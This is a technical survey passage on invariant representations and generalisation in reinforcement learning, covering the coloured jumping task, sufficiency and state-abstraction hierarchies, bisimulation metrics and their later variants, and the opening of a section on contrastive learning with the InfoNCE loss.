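# Invariant representations and task-relevant change in reinforcement learning generalisation

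## Nuisance variables, relevant variables and what a representation discards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a video game, learns from rewards which actions to take. An agent that has mastered a task in one setting often fails at what a person would call the same task in another. Repainting the wall behind a robot arm can cause such a failure, because the agent works from camera images and a new wall colour changes a large share of the pixels. A common remedy is to give the agent an internal description of the image that leaves out wall colour. But if colour is irrelevant throughout training and starts to matter afterwards, an agent whose description omits it cannot respond to it.

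Researchers disagree about what a representation should keep. Some would keep whatever affects the reward and how the environment changes. Others would keep what stays the same under a chosen set of image alterations, or only what affects the best action. Some try to encode every factor of variation separately, and others give the agent the changing variable as an extra input. Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions: whether anything in training can reveal which features will matter later, and whether the improvements reported in papers come from the mechanisms credited for them.

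### Decision processes, policies and encoders

An agent's situation is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The return of an episode (one run of the task) is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy π∗ maximises the expected return. Q∗(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The best action in s is the one with the highest Q∗, and many algorithms, including Q-learning, estimate Q∗ and derive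 a policy from the estimate.

An agent with a camera receives images of the environment rather than its state. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, write this relation as o = h(s), where s is the underlying variables of the environment, such as positions and colours, h is an unknown function, and o is the resulting image. An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the image into a list of features z, and the policy acts on z alone. The word "representation" covers both the encoder and the features. A representation is invariant to a variable if z stays the same when that variable changes. It aliases two different states if it gives both the same z, so the policy must treat them alike. Invariance is deliberate aliasing, and whether it helps or harms depends on which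 states share the same z.

An MDP describes a single environment, while generalisation concerns a family of them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses the contextual MDP, which adds a set of contexts and assigns each context c an MDP with its own transition function and reward function Rᶜ. The context, which may be a friction coefficient, a colour or the position of a goal, stays fixed within an episode and differs between environments. The agent is trained in some contexts and tested in others. Zero-shot generalisation is performance in the unseen contexts without further training, and adaptation is the recovery of performance through continued training in those contexts.

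An agent cannot always adapt to a change through further training. Chapman and colleagues point out that safety may rule out deploying an unfinished agent, and that training during deployment can be too expensive. Further training can also fail. Dunion and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents often failed to regain the optimal policy after a change, because continued training could not undo their overfitting to the old environment. Zero-shot generalisation requires no further training, but Chapman and colleagues call it impossible from only a few contexts without added structure or prior knowledge. They assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the context and that the agent observes their rates of change, so it can extrapolate from a single context to nearby ones. This suits variables such as friction or mass, but not a two-valued variable that reverses the best action, because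 there is no gradual change from which to extrapolate.

### The coloured jumping task

The jumping task, a small video game introduced by Tachet des Combes and colleagues in 2018, illustrates these distinctions. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) used it as a case study. The agent is a white block that moves along a floor towards an obstacle and observes only the pixels of the screen. It has two actions, "right" and "jump", and jumping moves it up and to the right. It must jump at one specific distance from the obstacle or it will eventually hit it, so a perfect run is a series of "right" moves, one jump, and more "right" moves. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each time step and a bonus of 100 for reaching the right-hand edge of the screen. The episode ends if it touches the obstacle.

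The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can lie at 11 heights, which makes 286 tasks. The agent trains on 18 of them and is tested on the other 268 without further training. It learns by imitating optimal runs, each of which contains a single jump, so it has 18 examples of jumping.

In Agarwal and colleagues' coloured version, the obstacle is red or green. The agent must jump over a red obstacle but strike a green one to earn a high return. Training includes 18 tasks of each colour. The green tasks are easier because a collision needs no timing.

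The context here consists of the obstacle's position, its colour and the height of the floor. Floor height is a nuisance variable, a property that does not affect the optimal action in the tasks considered. Position and colour are relevant variables, which do affect it. Whether a variable is relevant depends on the task. If the obstacles in the original game were red and green but the agent still had to clear all of them, colour would be a nuisance variable. The pixels would be the same as in the coloured version and only the reward would differ, so images alone cannot show whether colour is relevant.

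### Three kinds of change

Suppose the floor appears at a height that was absent from training. The right action at each distance from the obstacle does not change. If the encoder produces the same z at every height, the policy receives inputs it was trained on and behaves as it did in training. Researchers designed most invariance methods for this case. But the encoder must also be invariant at the new height, and training can check this only at the old ones. A network that maps three training heights to one z may still map a fourth to a different z.

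If the obstacle moves to a new place, the agent has to jump at a point on the screen where it may never have jumped before, and an encoder that ignores floor height does not help with that. Invariance to nuisance variables determines what z leaves out, but not how z arranges the rest. This is Dunion and colleagues' main criticism of methods that train encoders to ignore distracting detail.

Two encoders that both ignore floor height can generalise differently, depending on how they arrange the relevant variables. If an encoder stores the horizontal positions of agent and obstacle as two unrelated codes, the policy in effect memorises a jumping point for each obstacle position it has met and has none for a new position. If the encoder instead stores the gap between agent and obstacle, the policy can handle new positions because the correct gap is the same in every task. The gap encoder is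 also invariant to shifts that move agent and obstacle together, so invariance does help with relevant variables once a person or a training signal has picked out the right combination of them, but ignoring floor height is not enough to identify that combination.

In a change of relevance, a variable that was a nuisance in training affects the optimal action at test time. Suppose the agent trains on obstacles that it must always jump over, and at test time meets green ones that it must strike. Colour now matters because the reward function Rᶜ of the green contexts differs from every reward function in training. A change in the dynamics can have the same effect. If high floors were springy, so that a jump carried the agent farther, floor height would begin to determine where to jump. In either case, an encoder that has become invariant to the variable fails because it discards information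 the agent now needs.

The encoder can lose colour in two ways. The designer may have removed it, for instance by recolouring the training images at random so that colour predicts nothing. Or training may have contained no sign that colour mattered, because every obstacle was red. In the second case the encoder might keep colour by accident, but that would not help the agent with its first green obstacle, since nothing in training has connected green with striking. The agent may well keep jumping competently, a problem closely related to that of agents that pursue the wrong goal after training. A surviving colour feature can make adaptation easier, because continued training then only has to attach a new action to a feature already in z. If colour is missing from z, the encoder has to change too, and if the designer has frozen the encoder, no further training of the policy will help.

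One response is domain randomisation, which varies everything during training. It is common in robotics, where Chapman and colleagues credit it with producing policies that better tolerate uncertain parameters. Dunion and colleagues object that engineers may not know which variations the agent will meet, and that training on the full set is slow and can yield a policy that compromises between many conditions. Domain randomisation can also mislead the agent when a variable's relevance changes. Varying the colour of obstacles while the reward stays the same gives the agent evidence that colour does not matter. Only training tasks in which the best action depends on colour would give it evidence that colour matters.

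### What aliasing costs

The damage is easy to work out in an idealised case. The figures that follow are an illustration, not a measurement. Take an encoder that is perfect except that z contains no trace of obstacle colour, and let a fraction p of the obstacles be red. A red and a green obstacle in the same place produce the same z, so the policy must jump with the same probability q at both. It succeeds with probability q on red obstacles and 1 − q on green ones, which gives an overall success rate of

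pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For a given p, this is linear in q, so it is maximised at q = 0 or q = 1. The agent does best either by always jumping, which succeeds on a fraction p of obstacles, or by always striking, which succeeds on 1 − p. The best possible success rate is therefore max(p, 1 − p). With an even split of colours, that is 50%. With nine red obstacles in ten, it is 90%, because the agent succeeds on every red obstacle and fails on every green one. A larger policy network or longer training cannot raise this limit, because the colour information is lost before the policy acts. The agent also cannot test an obstacle before deciding, since contact ends the episode.

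The same formula gives the reduction in training performance from dropping colour. When most obstacles are red, the reduction is 1 − p, which is ten percentage points at p = 0.9, one point at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 1. Performance on green obstacles is zero in all three cases. So if training contains only red obstacles, an encoder that drops colour gets the same training score as one that keeps it, and any pressure towards compact representations will favour the encoder that drops it.

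Reinforcement learning agents maximise return rather than the number of successes, so if striking a green obstacle earned a much larger reward than clearing a red one, a colour-blind agent might always strike, even if red were more common. Unequal rewards change the proportion of red to green at which the agent switches actions, but it still can't choose the right action for both colours. In the experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, half the training tasks were red and half green, and randomising the colour of the images lowered success on the red ones. They also describe a task where the agent must go left or right to reach a goal. Mirroring the image reverses the correct action, so an encoder trained to ignore mirroring gives the same representation to states that require opposite actions.

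### Sufficiency for a set of reward functions

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives two exact definitions of what it means for a representation to avoid harmful aliasing, both relative to a set of reward functions. A representation φ is π∗-sufficient for the set if, for every reward function r in it, φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies that the optimal policy for r is the same in s₁ and s₂. It is Q∗-sufficient if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies that, for every r in the set and every action a, Q∗ has the same value in s₁ and s₂. Q∗-sufficiency implies π∗-sufficiency, because equal values entail equal best actions, but the converse does not hold.

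In the jumping task, for example, an encoder that stores only the gap to the obstacle is π∗-sufficient in the uncoloured game, because the gap determines the best action. But the encoder is not Q∗-sufficient, because two states with the same gap can have different values if they lie at different distances from the right-hand edge. Without discounting, an agent that plays perfectly will collect another 130 points if it is 30 steps from the edge, and 110 if it is 10 steps away.

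Whether a representation is π∗-sufficient depends on the set of reward functions. Let r₁ be the reward for clearing every obstacle and r₂ the reward for clearing red ones and striking green ones. An encoder that discards colour is π∗-sufficient for r₁ alone but not for any set that contains r₂. Adding a reward function to the set can only add requirements, so calling a representation "sufficient" means little unless the set is specified. Sufficiency means only that the representation can express an optimal policy for each reward function in the set. An agent whose encoder is sufficient for both r₁ and r₂ still needs a way to detect that the reward has switched from one to the other.

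Rakelly and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions (data from every state and exact optimisation), one training objective produces a representation sufficient for every possible reward function. The objective makes the current features and action as informative as possible about the next features. The resulting representation may omit noise that is random at every step, but it has to retain everything predictable, even if no task will ever need it. They conjecture that no smaller representation would serve for all policies. If they are right, a designer who wants protection against every change of reward must give up most of the benefit of discarding information.

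Their experiments show that an encoder can lose information the task requires. In a game called *catcher*, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained an encoder on 50,000 random moves to retain whatever helps identify which action led from one state to a later one, then froze it and trained an agent on its features. The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit, so this objective does not reward encoding the fruit. Agents trained on these features learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return, and a separate network trained to recover the fruit's position from the features made large errors. Similarly, a car does not control a traffic light, so an encoder trained this way might leave out the light's colour.

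### The hierarchy of state abstractions

Both definitions have roots in older work on state abstraction. A state abstraction is a rule that groups states and lets the agent act on the groups, so it is the tabular precursor of the encoder. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders the known rules from finest to coarsest. A companion paper on transfer, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), restates the scheme and its guarantees. The table gives the five levels, finest first, for a single reward function.

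| What merged states must share | Is the best plan on merged states optimal in the original MDP? | Does Q-learning on merged states find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The optimal value of every action (Q∗) | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimated values may not settle |
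| The best action only (π∗) | Not always | Not always |

The finest level is bisimulation, which the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls "model-irrelevance abstraction". Q∗-sufficiency corresponds to the middle row and π∗-sufficiency to the last row. Rakelly and colleagues extend both kinds of sufficiency to sets of reward functions and to encoders with random output.

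As the last row shows, an algorithm may miss the optimal policy when states that share a best action are merged, even though the policy can still be expressed. A toy example illustrates why. At a fork in a corridor, turning left gives no reward and leads to room A, while turning right gives a reward of 1 and leads to room B. In either room the best action is to press a button, which gives 10 in A and 0 in B; the only alternative gives −1. Ignoring discounting, the agent should turn left and collect 10. Since the two rooms share a best action, the coarsest rule merges them, and Q-learning estimates one value v for the merged room, some mixture of 10 and 0. It computes 0 + v for the left turn and 1 + v for the right turn, so it prefers the right turn whatever v is. The algorithm compares actions through the values of the states they lead to, and merging the rooms removes the difference between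 those values. The next finer rule would have kept the rooms apart, because their best actions have different values.

The difficulty therefore depends on how the agent learns. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which compares whole policies by their returns, may still work at the coarsest level. An agent that imitates optimal actions, as in the jumping task, also avoids the problem because it never estimates values. Finer levels still leave some obstacles to learning. Q∗-sufficiency guarantees that Q-learning eventually converges, but Rakelly and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee convergence in a reasonable time. For agents that learn a model of the environment and plan with it, Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) observe in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that the usual guarantees do not simply carry over when the agent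 receives only abstract states. Two situations are rarely identical, so exact merging is too strict for most uses. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) therefore study rules that merge nearly equivalent states with a bounded loss in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*.

The choice of abstraction level also affects whether a representation retains variables that a later task makes relevant. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that rises with the current colour. The best action never depends on colour, but the value of the colour-changing action does. Preserving Q∗ therefore requires colour and both coordinates. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the two coordinates. Preserving the best action alone requires just one coordinate, but standard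 planning with only that coordinate goes wrong. An agent at the Q∗ level would still have colour available if a later task made it relevant, but more by luck than foresight, since all three levels discard the counter.

Knowing which variables are safe to ignore requires knowing the solution, or at least the model, which is a problem for a method meant to make the solution easier to find. Jong and Stone, who proposed the best-action criterion in 2005 under the name "policy irrelevance", suggested discovering abstractions in easy tasks and transferring them to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues generalised this idea cautiously, by solving several source tasks and keeping any variable that at least one of them needs. Their guarantees for the new task assume a large number of source tasks, and they concede that the retained variables may not be enough when the sources are few or the target is unusual.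 For example, if the source tasks contain only red obstacles, the rule would not keep colour. In 2018, *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* introduced abstractions whose guarantee holds with respect to a distribution of tasks. This makes the dependence on the choice of tasks explicit, since the guarantee covers green obstacles to the extent that the distribution contains them.

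## Bisimulation: keeping what affects reward and dynamics

An encoder trained to reconstruct its input image has to store the clouds above a motorway, even though they do not affect how the car should drive. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, instead use reward to determine what the encoder stores. They treat a feature as relevant if it influences the current reward, or if it influences other features that influence later rewards. The encoder can drop all other features because they cannot change the return, whatever the agent does. The designer does not have to list the nuisance variables, because the encoder learns what to ignore from the rewards and transitions in the training data.

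Bisimulation, the finest level in the hierarchy of state abstractions, makes this idea exact. Two states are the same if they give the same rewards and lead to states that are themselves the same. Formally, an equivalence relation between states is a bisimulation relation if any two equivalent states sᵢ and sⱼ satisfy two conditions for every action a:

R(sᵢ, a) = R(sⱼ, a)

P(G | sᵢ, a) = P(G | sⱼ, a) for every group G of equivalent states.

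P(G | s, a) is the total probability that action a leads from s to a state in G. The two states can therefore have different successors, as long as those successors fall into the same groups with the same probabilities.

### From a relation to a distance

The relation is all or nothing: a reward difference of one millionth is enough to separate two states. In 2004 Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced it with a distance, the bisimulation metric, which Zhang and colleagues give in this form:

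d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₐ [ (1 − c)·|R(sᵢ, a) − R(sⱼ, a)| + c·W(P(· | sᵢ, a), P(· | sⱼ, a); d) ].

The constant c (0 ≤ c < 1) sets how much the future counts relative to the present. W is the Wasserstein, or "earth mover's", distance between two probability distributions. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If every action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance d between the two next states.

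Because d appears on both sides of the equation, it is computed by iteration. All distances start at zero, and each round puts the current distances into the right-hand side to get new ones. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most c, so the distances converge to a single solution. In that solution, two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

The maximum runs over all actions, including foolish ones, and is hard to compute for images. Castro (2020) therefore compares states only under the actions that a given policy π takes:

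dπ(sᵢ, sⱼ) = |rπ(sᵢ) − rπ(sⱼ)| + γ·W(Pπ(· | sᵢ), Pπ(· | sⱼ); dπ).

Here rπ(s) is the average reward of π's actions in s, and Pπ(· | s) is the distribution of next states under those actions. The weights on the two terms vary between papers. For example, *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) gives each term its own coefficient.

### The metric worked by hand

A simplified jumping task with five states illustrates the recursion. In "near red" and "near green", the agent stands right in front of an obstacle of that colour. In "far red" and "far green", it stands one step further back. From a far state, both actions give no reward and lead to the near state of the same colour. From a near state, both actions lead to an end state where nothing more happens. Let c be 0.9, so reward differences have a weight of 0.1.

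In the first version, the agent earns 1 for jumping and 0 for striking, whatever the obstacle's colour. In the second version, it earns 1 for jumping at a red obstacle or striking at a green one, and 0 for the wrong action. The table gives the exact metric after each of three rounds, and further rounds do not change it.

| Pair of states | Colour does not affect reward | Colour affects reward |
|---|---|---|
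| Near red and near green | 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Far red and far green | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.09, 0.09 |
| Near red and far red | 0.1, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.1, 0.19, 0.19 |

In the first version, the distance between the two colours stays at zero, because every action earns the same reward at both and leads to states that are still at distance zero. An encoder that reproduces these distances discards colour but keeps position. In the second version, the near states separate in the first round. The far states separate one round later, by 0.9 × 0.1, because their successors now differ. An obstacle k steps further away would give a distance of 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ, so colour affects the metric many steps before it affects reward.

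Castro's version gives a different answer in the second task. The optimal policy jumps at red and strikes at green, earning a reward of 1 each time before reaching the end state. The distance between near red and near green is therefore |1 − 1| + γ × 0 = 0, although the two states require opposite actions. The formula compares the policy's rewards and the states it reaches, but not its actions. This matters in practice because nearly all practical methods use some policy-dependent version rather than the exact metric.

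### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Deep Bisimulation for Control, by Zhang and colleagues, trains an encoder by gradient descent so that distances between features match bisimulation distances. They believed it was the first method to do so. The agent encodes a short stack of recent images, acts, and stores the transition in a replay buffer. It then draws a batch of stored transitions and pairs each with another at random by shuffling a copy of the batch. It performs three updates in turn because a single combined loss was less stable.

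The first update trains the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns action values alongside the policy. Errors in the values also adjust the encoder. The second update trains the encoder to minimise

J(φ) = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ·W₂(P̂(· | z̄ᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | z̄ⱼ, aⱼ)) )².

The first term sums the absolute differences between the entries of the two feature lists. The other two terms form its target, which is the difference between the stored rewards plus the discounted distance between the predicted next features. P̂ is a transition model that predicts the next features as a Gaussian distribution, and the bar means that the update treats the features under it as constants. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for Gaussians. The third update trains the transition model on the features that actually came next. A reward model, which predicts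 the reward from the features, also helps train the encoder.

Suppose two images show a robot in the same pose in front of different videos. Their features are 5 apart, their rewards are equal, and the model predicts next features that are also 5 apart. With γ = 0.99, the loss sets a target distance of 4.95 between the two images' features. Only the discount reduces the distance, so in this idealised case the distance takes about 69 rounds to halve.

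**The value bound.** If one merges all states that lie within ε of each other, Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the optimal value of any state by

2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)).

If the learned distances differ from the true ones by up to L, the numerator becomes 2ε + 2L. With exact distances, the bound falls to zero as ε does, so merging only bisimilar states introduces no error in the values. For larger ε, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, as in the paper's experiments, and c also at 0.99, it is 20,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.005.

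A more serious problem is that the proof uses a theorem by Ferns and colleagues about the metric that takes the maximum over actions, while the encoder learns a policy-dependent distance. The two-colour task shows that the theorem does not hold for this distance. Near red and near green are at distance zero under the optimal policy, so ε can be zero, and the bound then implies no loss. But an agent that merges them loses half the optimal value when the colours are evenly split, as with the colour-blind encoder earlier.

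The **causal ancestors** of the reward are the variables that affect it, directly or through other variables. If the reward depends on a robot's speed and the speed depends on its joint angles, both are ancestors, but a video playing behind the robot is not. Zhang and colleagues prove that grouping states by the bisimulation metric keeps only the ancestors. Changing any other variable doesn't affect present or future rewards, so the distance between the original and changed states is zero, whereas changing an ancestor can make it positive. This proof also uses the maximum over actions. The representation should therefore still work when day changes to night, and it should work for any new reward whose ancestors are all among those of the old reward. The same reasoning connects bisimulation to invariant causal prediction, a method that compares several training environments and is discussed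 in a later section.

Zhang and colleagues tested Deep Bisimulation for Control on nine simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark, with three kinds of background. With a plain background, SLAC, a method that reconstructs images, generally did best. With coloured circles that moved like gas particles, the scores of Deep Bisimulation for Control held steady while the others began to fall. With natural videos, Deep Bisimulation for Control did substantially better than the rest. Agents trained with the circles also transferred to the videos without further training.

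To test transfer to new rewards, the paper froze an encoder trained on a walking task and trained new policies on its features for standing and running. The features sufficed for both. But all three rewards depend on the same body's posture and speed, so the experiment covers only the case in which the theory predicts success. The paper also says, without testing it, that transfer would fail if a later task required the robot to pick up objects, because an encoder trained for walking would ignore them.

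In the driving test, the agent had to drive as far as it could along a simulated motorway with 20 other vehicles, using five cameras that together covered 300 degrees. It averaged 179 metres, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic on raw images and 107 for DeepMDP, a method that trains its encoder to predict rewards and next features. However, its crashes were more violent than DeepMDP's (an intensity of 2,673 against 1,958). The learning curves are based on three runs per method.

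These 2020 results have not held up well. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), Luo, Ni and colleagues studied 370 task configurations and found the method consistently the weakest of seven. The section on benchmarks examines their study.

### Noise that cannot matter

To say precisely when a metric removes noise, Luo and colleagues use the exogenous block Markov decision process, which Efroni and colleagues introduced in 2021. In a block process, a hidden state z generates each observation x, and no two hidden states can generate the same observation, so x always determines z. The exogenous version splits z into a task-relevant state s and noise ξ, with

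p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a)·p(ξ′ | ξ)

and a reward R(s, a) in which ξ does not appear. For a robot in front of a video, s holds positions and velocities, and ξ is the number of the current frame. The robot cannot influence the video, and the video can influence neither the robot nor the reward. An encoder achieves perfect denoising if it gives two observations the same features whenever they share s, and different features whenever they do not.

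The exact metric assigns distance zero to any two observations with the same s. In the iteration that computes it, all distances start at zero. The two observations give the same reward for every action, and their next task-relevant states have the same distribution, so we can match each possible successor of the first with a successor of the second that has the same s′. In each round, these matched pairs are at distance zero from the previous round, so W is also zero and the distance between the two observations stays at zero.

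The argument requires the agent to take the same action for both observations. Under the policy-dependent metric, the actions may differ because the policy's choice depends on the whole observation, including the noise. Luo and colleagues report that this metric removes noise if the policy ignores ξ, but is not guaranteed to do so for other policies, even optimal ones.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 9 now and ends the episode, while another gives nothing now and 10 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, both have a discounted return of 9, so a policy that takes the first in front of a blue wall and the second in front of a grey wall is optimal. Yet the two observations differ by |9 − 0| in immediate reward, and their successors are 10 apart, so the distance between the observations is 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. An encoder that matched this metric would have to store the colour of the wall. This can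 also happen without a tie, since an agent early in training may respond to the background, and its encoder is then trained to preserve it.

Practical implementations depart further from the theory. The policy-dependent metric is defined for the current policy, but the stored rewards come from older ones. The transition model is approximate, and the encoder is also trained on other losses that compete with the metric loss. MICo, a variant by Castro and colleagues (2021), avoids computing W by averaging the distance between independently sampled next states. As a result, it generally assigns a positive distance to two observations with the same s, unless the policy and the environment are both deterministic.

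The exogenous process also cannot represent a change in relevance, because ξ by definition never affects the reward or the dynamics. If green obstacles appear that the agent must strike, colour moves from ξ into s. The result is a different decision process, and a proof about the old one does not guarantee anything about it.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the representation depends on one reward function. Zhang and colleagues concede this with their walking-robot example, but reply that the representation still works for every reward whose causal ancestors are all among those of the original reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which works with world models that predict features rather than pixels, removes the reward term. It argues that rewards would tie the representation to one task, whereas the transition term alone groups states that evolve alike under the same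 actions. But without rewards the recursion becomes d = γW(d), which holds if the distance between all states is zero, so something else in the training has to keep the states apart.

A second complaint is that states with different rewards can require the same action, and states with similar rewards can require different ones. If clearing a green obstacle gave a reward of 2 and clearing a red one gave 1, the agent should jump over both, but the exact metric would treat the two situations as different. The encoder would then have to store colour, and the policy might have to learn the same jump twice. Agarwal and colleagues designed the policy similarity metric to avoid this, and a later section compares the two metrics on the jumping task. One reply is that value-based algorithms such as Q-learning need these distinctions, as in the corridor example.

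The opposite error, merging red and green when they need different actions, is harder to defend because it discards a variable that already matters. In practice, other parts of training limit the damage. Soft actor-critic learns a value for each action, and it cannot fit the different values of jumping at red and green obstacles without colour, so its errors push the encoder to keep colour. Exploration also helps, because a mistaken jump at a green obstacle puts unequal rewards for red and green obstacles into the buffer. Neither remedy is part of the metric, so bisimulation does not deserve credit for any improvement they make to the representation.

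The encoder's training target includes the encoder's own distances, and only the rewards tie it to anything outside. If one transition in a thousand carries a reward, about 99.8% of random pairs have no reward difference. For those pairs, an encoder that maps every image to the same point has zero loss. This collapse is the extreme case of discarding too much. Distances can also keep growing, because moving features further apart raises the target they are supposed to match. *PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) credits Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) with analysing both failures.

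Luo and colleagues list three remedies that those two authors added to Deep Bisimulation for Control. The first rescales the features so that no distance exceeds the greatest reward difference divided by 1 − γ, which is the largest distance the rewards allow. This prevents runaway growth but not collapse. The second adds intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates itself, to provide reward differences where the task has none. The third, inverse dynamics, trains the encoder to identify the agent's actions. It cannot replace a missing reward signal, since an objective of this kind left the fruit out of the representation in Rakelly and colleagues' *catcher* game.

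### The revised metric of 2025

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind Deep Bisimulation for Control) identifies two faults in the policy-dependent recursion. The recursion compares average rewards, so it cannot distinguish a state whose reward is always 1/2 from one whose reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It also fixes the weights of present and future differences in advance, although the best balance may vary between tasks and during training.

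For the first fault they define two linked distances, U between states and G between state–action pairs:

U(sᵢ, sⱼ) = the average of G((sᵢ, aᵢ), (sⱼ, aⱼ)) over the policy's actions in each state

G((sᵢ, aᵢ), (sⱼ, aⱼ)) = |r(sᵢ, aᵢ) − r(sⱼ, aⱼ)| + γ × the average of U over the next states.

The recursion now averages the reward differences instead of taking the difference of average rewards, so this term is never smaller than before. The paper proves that the recursion converges to a unique solution, and that U is at least as large as the difference between the two states' values under π. To fix the second fault, the paper replaces the fixed weights with 1 − c and c, and lets the agent learn c.

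The paper's own example shows that a larger distance is not always more informative. In states s₁ and s₂, the policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability through partly different actions, and the old metric gives them a distance of zero. With the rewards stated in the paper, the new recursion gives 4/((2 − γ)(4 − γ)), twice the printed value. But the same calculation gives the same distance from s₁ to itself. The positive distance measures how random the rewards are under the policy and does not distinguish s₁ from s₂.

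The version used in training is more plausibly a repair. Its loss compares stored state–action pairs directly instead of averaging over actions, using a second network that takes the features and the action as input. In the two-colour task, jumping at red and jumping at green earn different rewards, so the loss requires different outputs, which the network can produce only if the features contain colour. This removes the old metric's worst error, provided that the buffer holds some wrong actions. If every obstacle in training must be jumped over, the pairs match and the features can still omit colour.

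With a learned weight c, the theorem in Deep Bisimulation for Control that relates distances to optimal values may not apply. The theorem requires c to be at least γ, but the learned c starts at 0.5 while γ is 0.99, and the agent adjusts c only to reduce the loss.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the new recursion in MICo and SimSR, a related method that measures the angle between features. They ran both on top of DrQ-v2, an algorithm that relies on data augmentation. The table shows the average return over three runs (six for DrQ-v2) on four of their nine control tasks after a million steps.

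| Task | MICo | MICo, revised | SimSR | SimSR, revised | DrQ-v2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 483 | 791 | 767 | 848 | 691 |
| Reacher hard | 307 | 963 | 95 | 857 | 572 |
| Quadruped walk | 249 | 652 | 575 | 786 | 680 |
| Hopper hop | 227 | 274 | 79 | 230 | 189 |

The original metrics often made DrQ-v2 worse. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight of the nine tasks, and the revised SimSR beat it on all nine. In tests on three of the tasks, removing either the state–action network or the learned weight usually lowered the score. TACO, a contrastive method, scored higher than both revised versions on five of the nine. All of these runs used the benchmark's default backgrounds, so they show faster learning on clean images but not whether the revised metric is better at ignoring nuisance variables.

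### Successors in 2026

Roh and colleagues leave the target metric alone and change how the encoder measures distance between features. Earlier methods used a fixed formula, such as the sum of absolute differences, which counts every direction in feature space alike. PAMD computes

δ(z, z′) = √( (z − z′)ᵀ G(z, z′) (z − z′) ),

where a small network chooses the matrix G for each pair and so decides which directions count. G is positive definite, which makes the distance positive whenever z and z′ differ, and a normalisation step stops the network from meeting its target by mere rescaling.

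Roh and colleagues showed why G is restricted by freezing an encoder and training only the distance on top of it. An unrestricted network soon brought the metric loss close to zero, although the features had not changed. Agents trained with such a network did much worse on a walking task. PAMD's loss levelled off while the encoder was frozen and fell further only when the encoder could also learn. So a low metric loss is not in itself evidence of a good representation.

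In a version of Deep Bisimulation for Control with a deterministic transition model, PAMD raised the average return from 350 to 524 on cheetah run and from 33 to 181 on hopper hop, over five runs. It also did clearly better on cheetah run when natural videos replaced the background. The tests cover only the DeepMind Control Suite and do not include the revised metric of 2025. Roh and colleagues note that the target metric's guarantees carry over unchanged. Its errors about noise and action carry over for the same reason.

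*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses bisimulation to justify its prediction losses rather than as a training target. It argues that these losses jointly approximate the bisimulation metric, and derives an error bound for action values from this. The bound is only as good as the approximation, which the paper supports by matching its losses to the terms of the metric's recursion.

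## Contrastive learning and data augmentation: invariance set by the choice of pairs

Contrastive learning doesn't need rewards, whereas bisimulation has little to learn from until rewards arrive. The designer chooses pairs of inputs that should mean the same thing, such as two crops of one camera image, and training gives paired inputs similar features and unrelated inputs different ones. This is useful because rewards are scarce and images are plentiful, so an agent can start learning features long before it succeeds at anything. The features are also not tied to a particular reward. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) adds that if the pixels show everything that matters about the state, the right representation might let an agent learn as fast from pixels as from the state itself.

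### The InfoNCE loss

A common choice is the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord and colleagues proposed in 2018. One input, the query, has features q. A second input, the positive, has features k₊ and should match the query. The other K − 1 inputs, the negatives, have features kᵢ and should not. The loss is

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / ( exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ) ],

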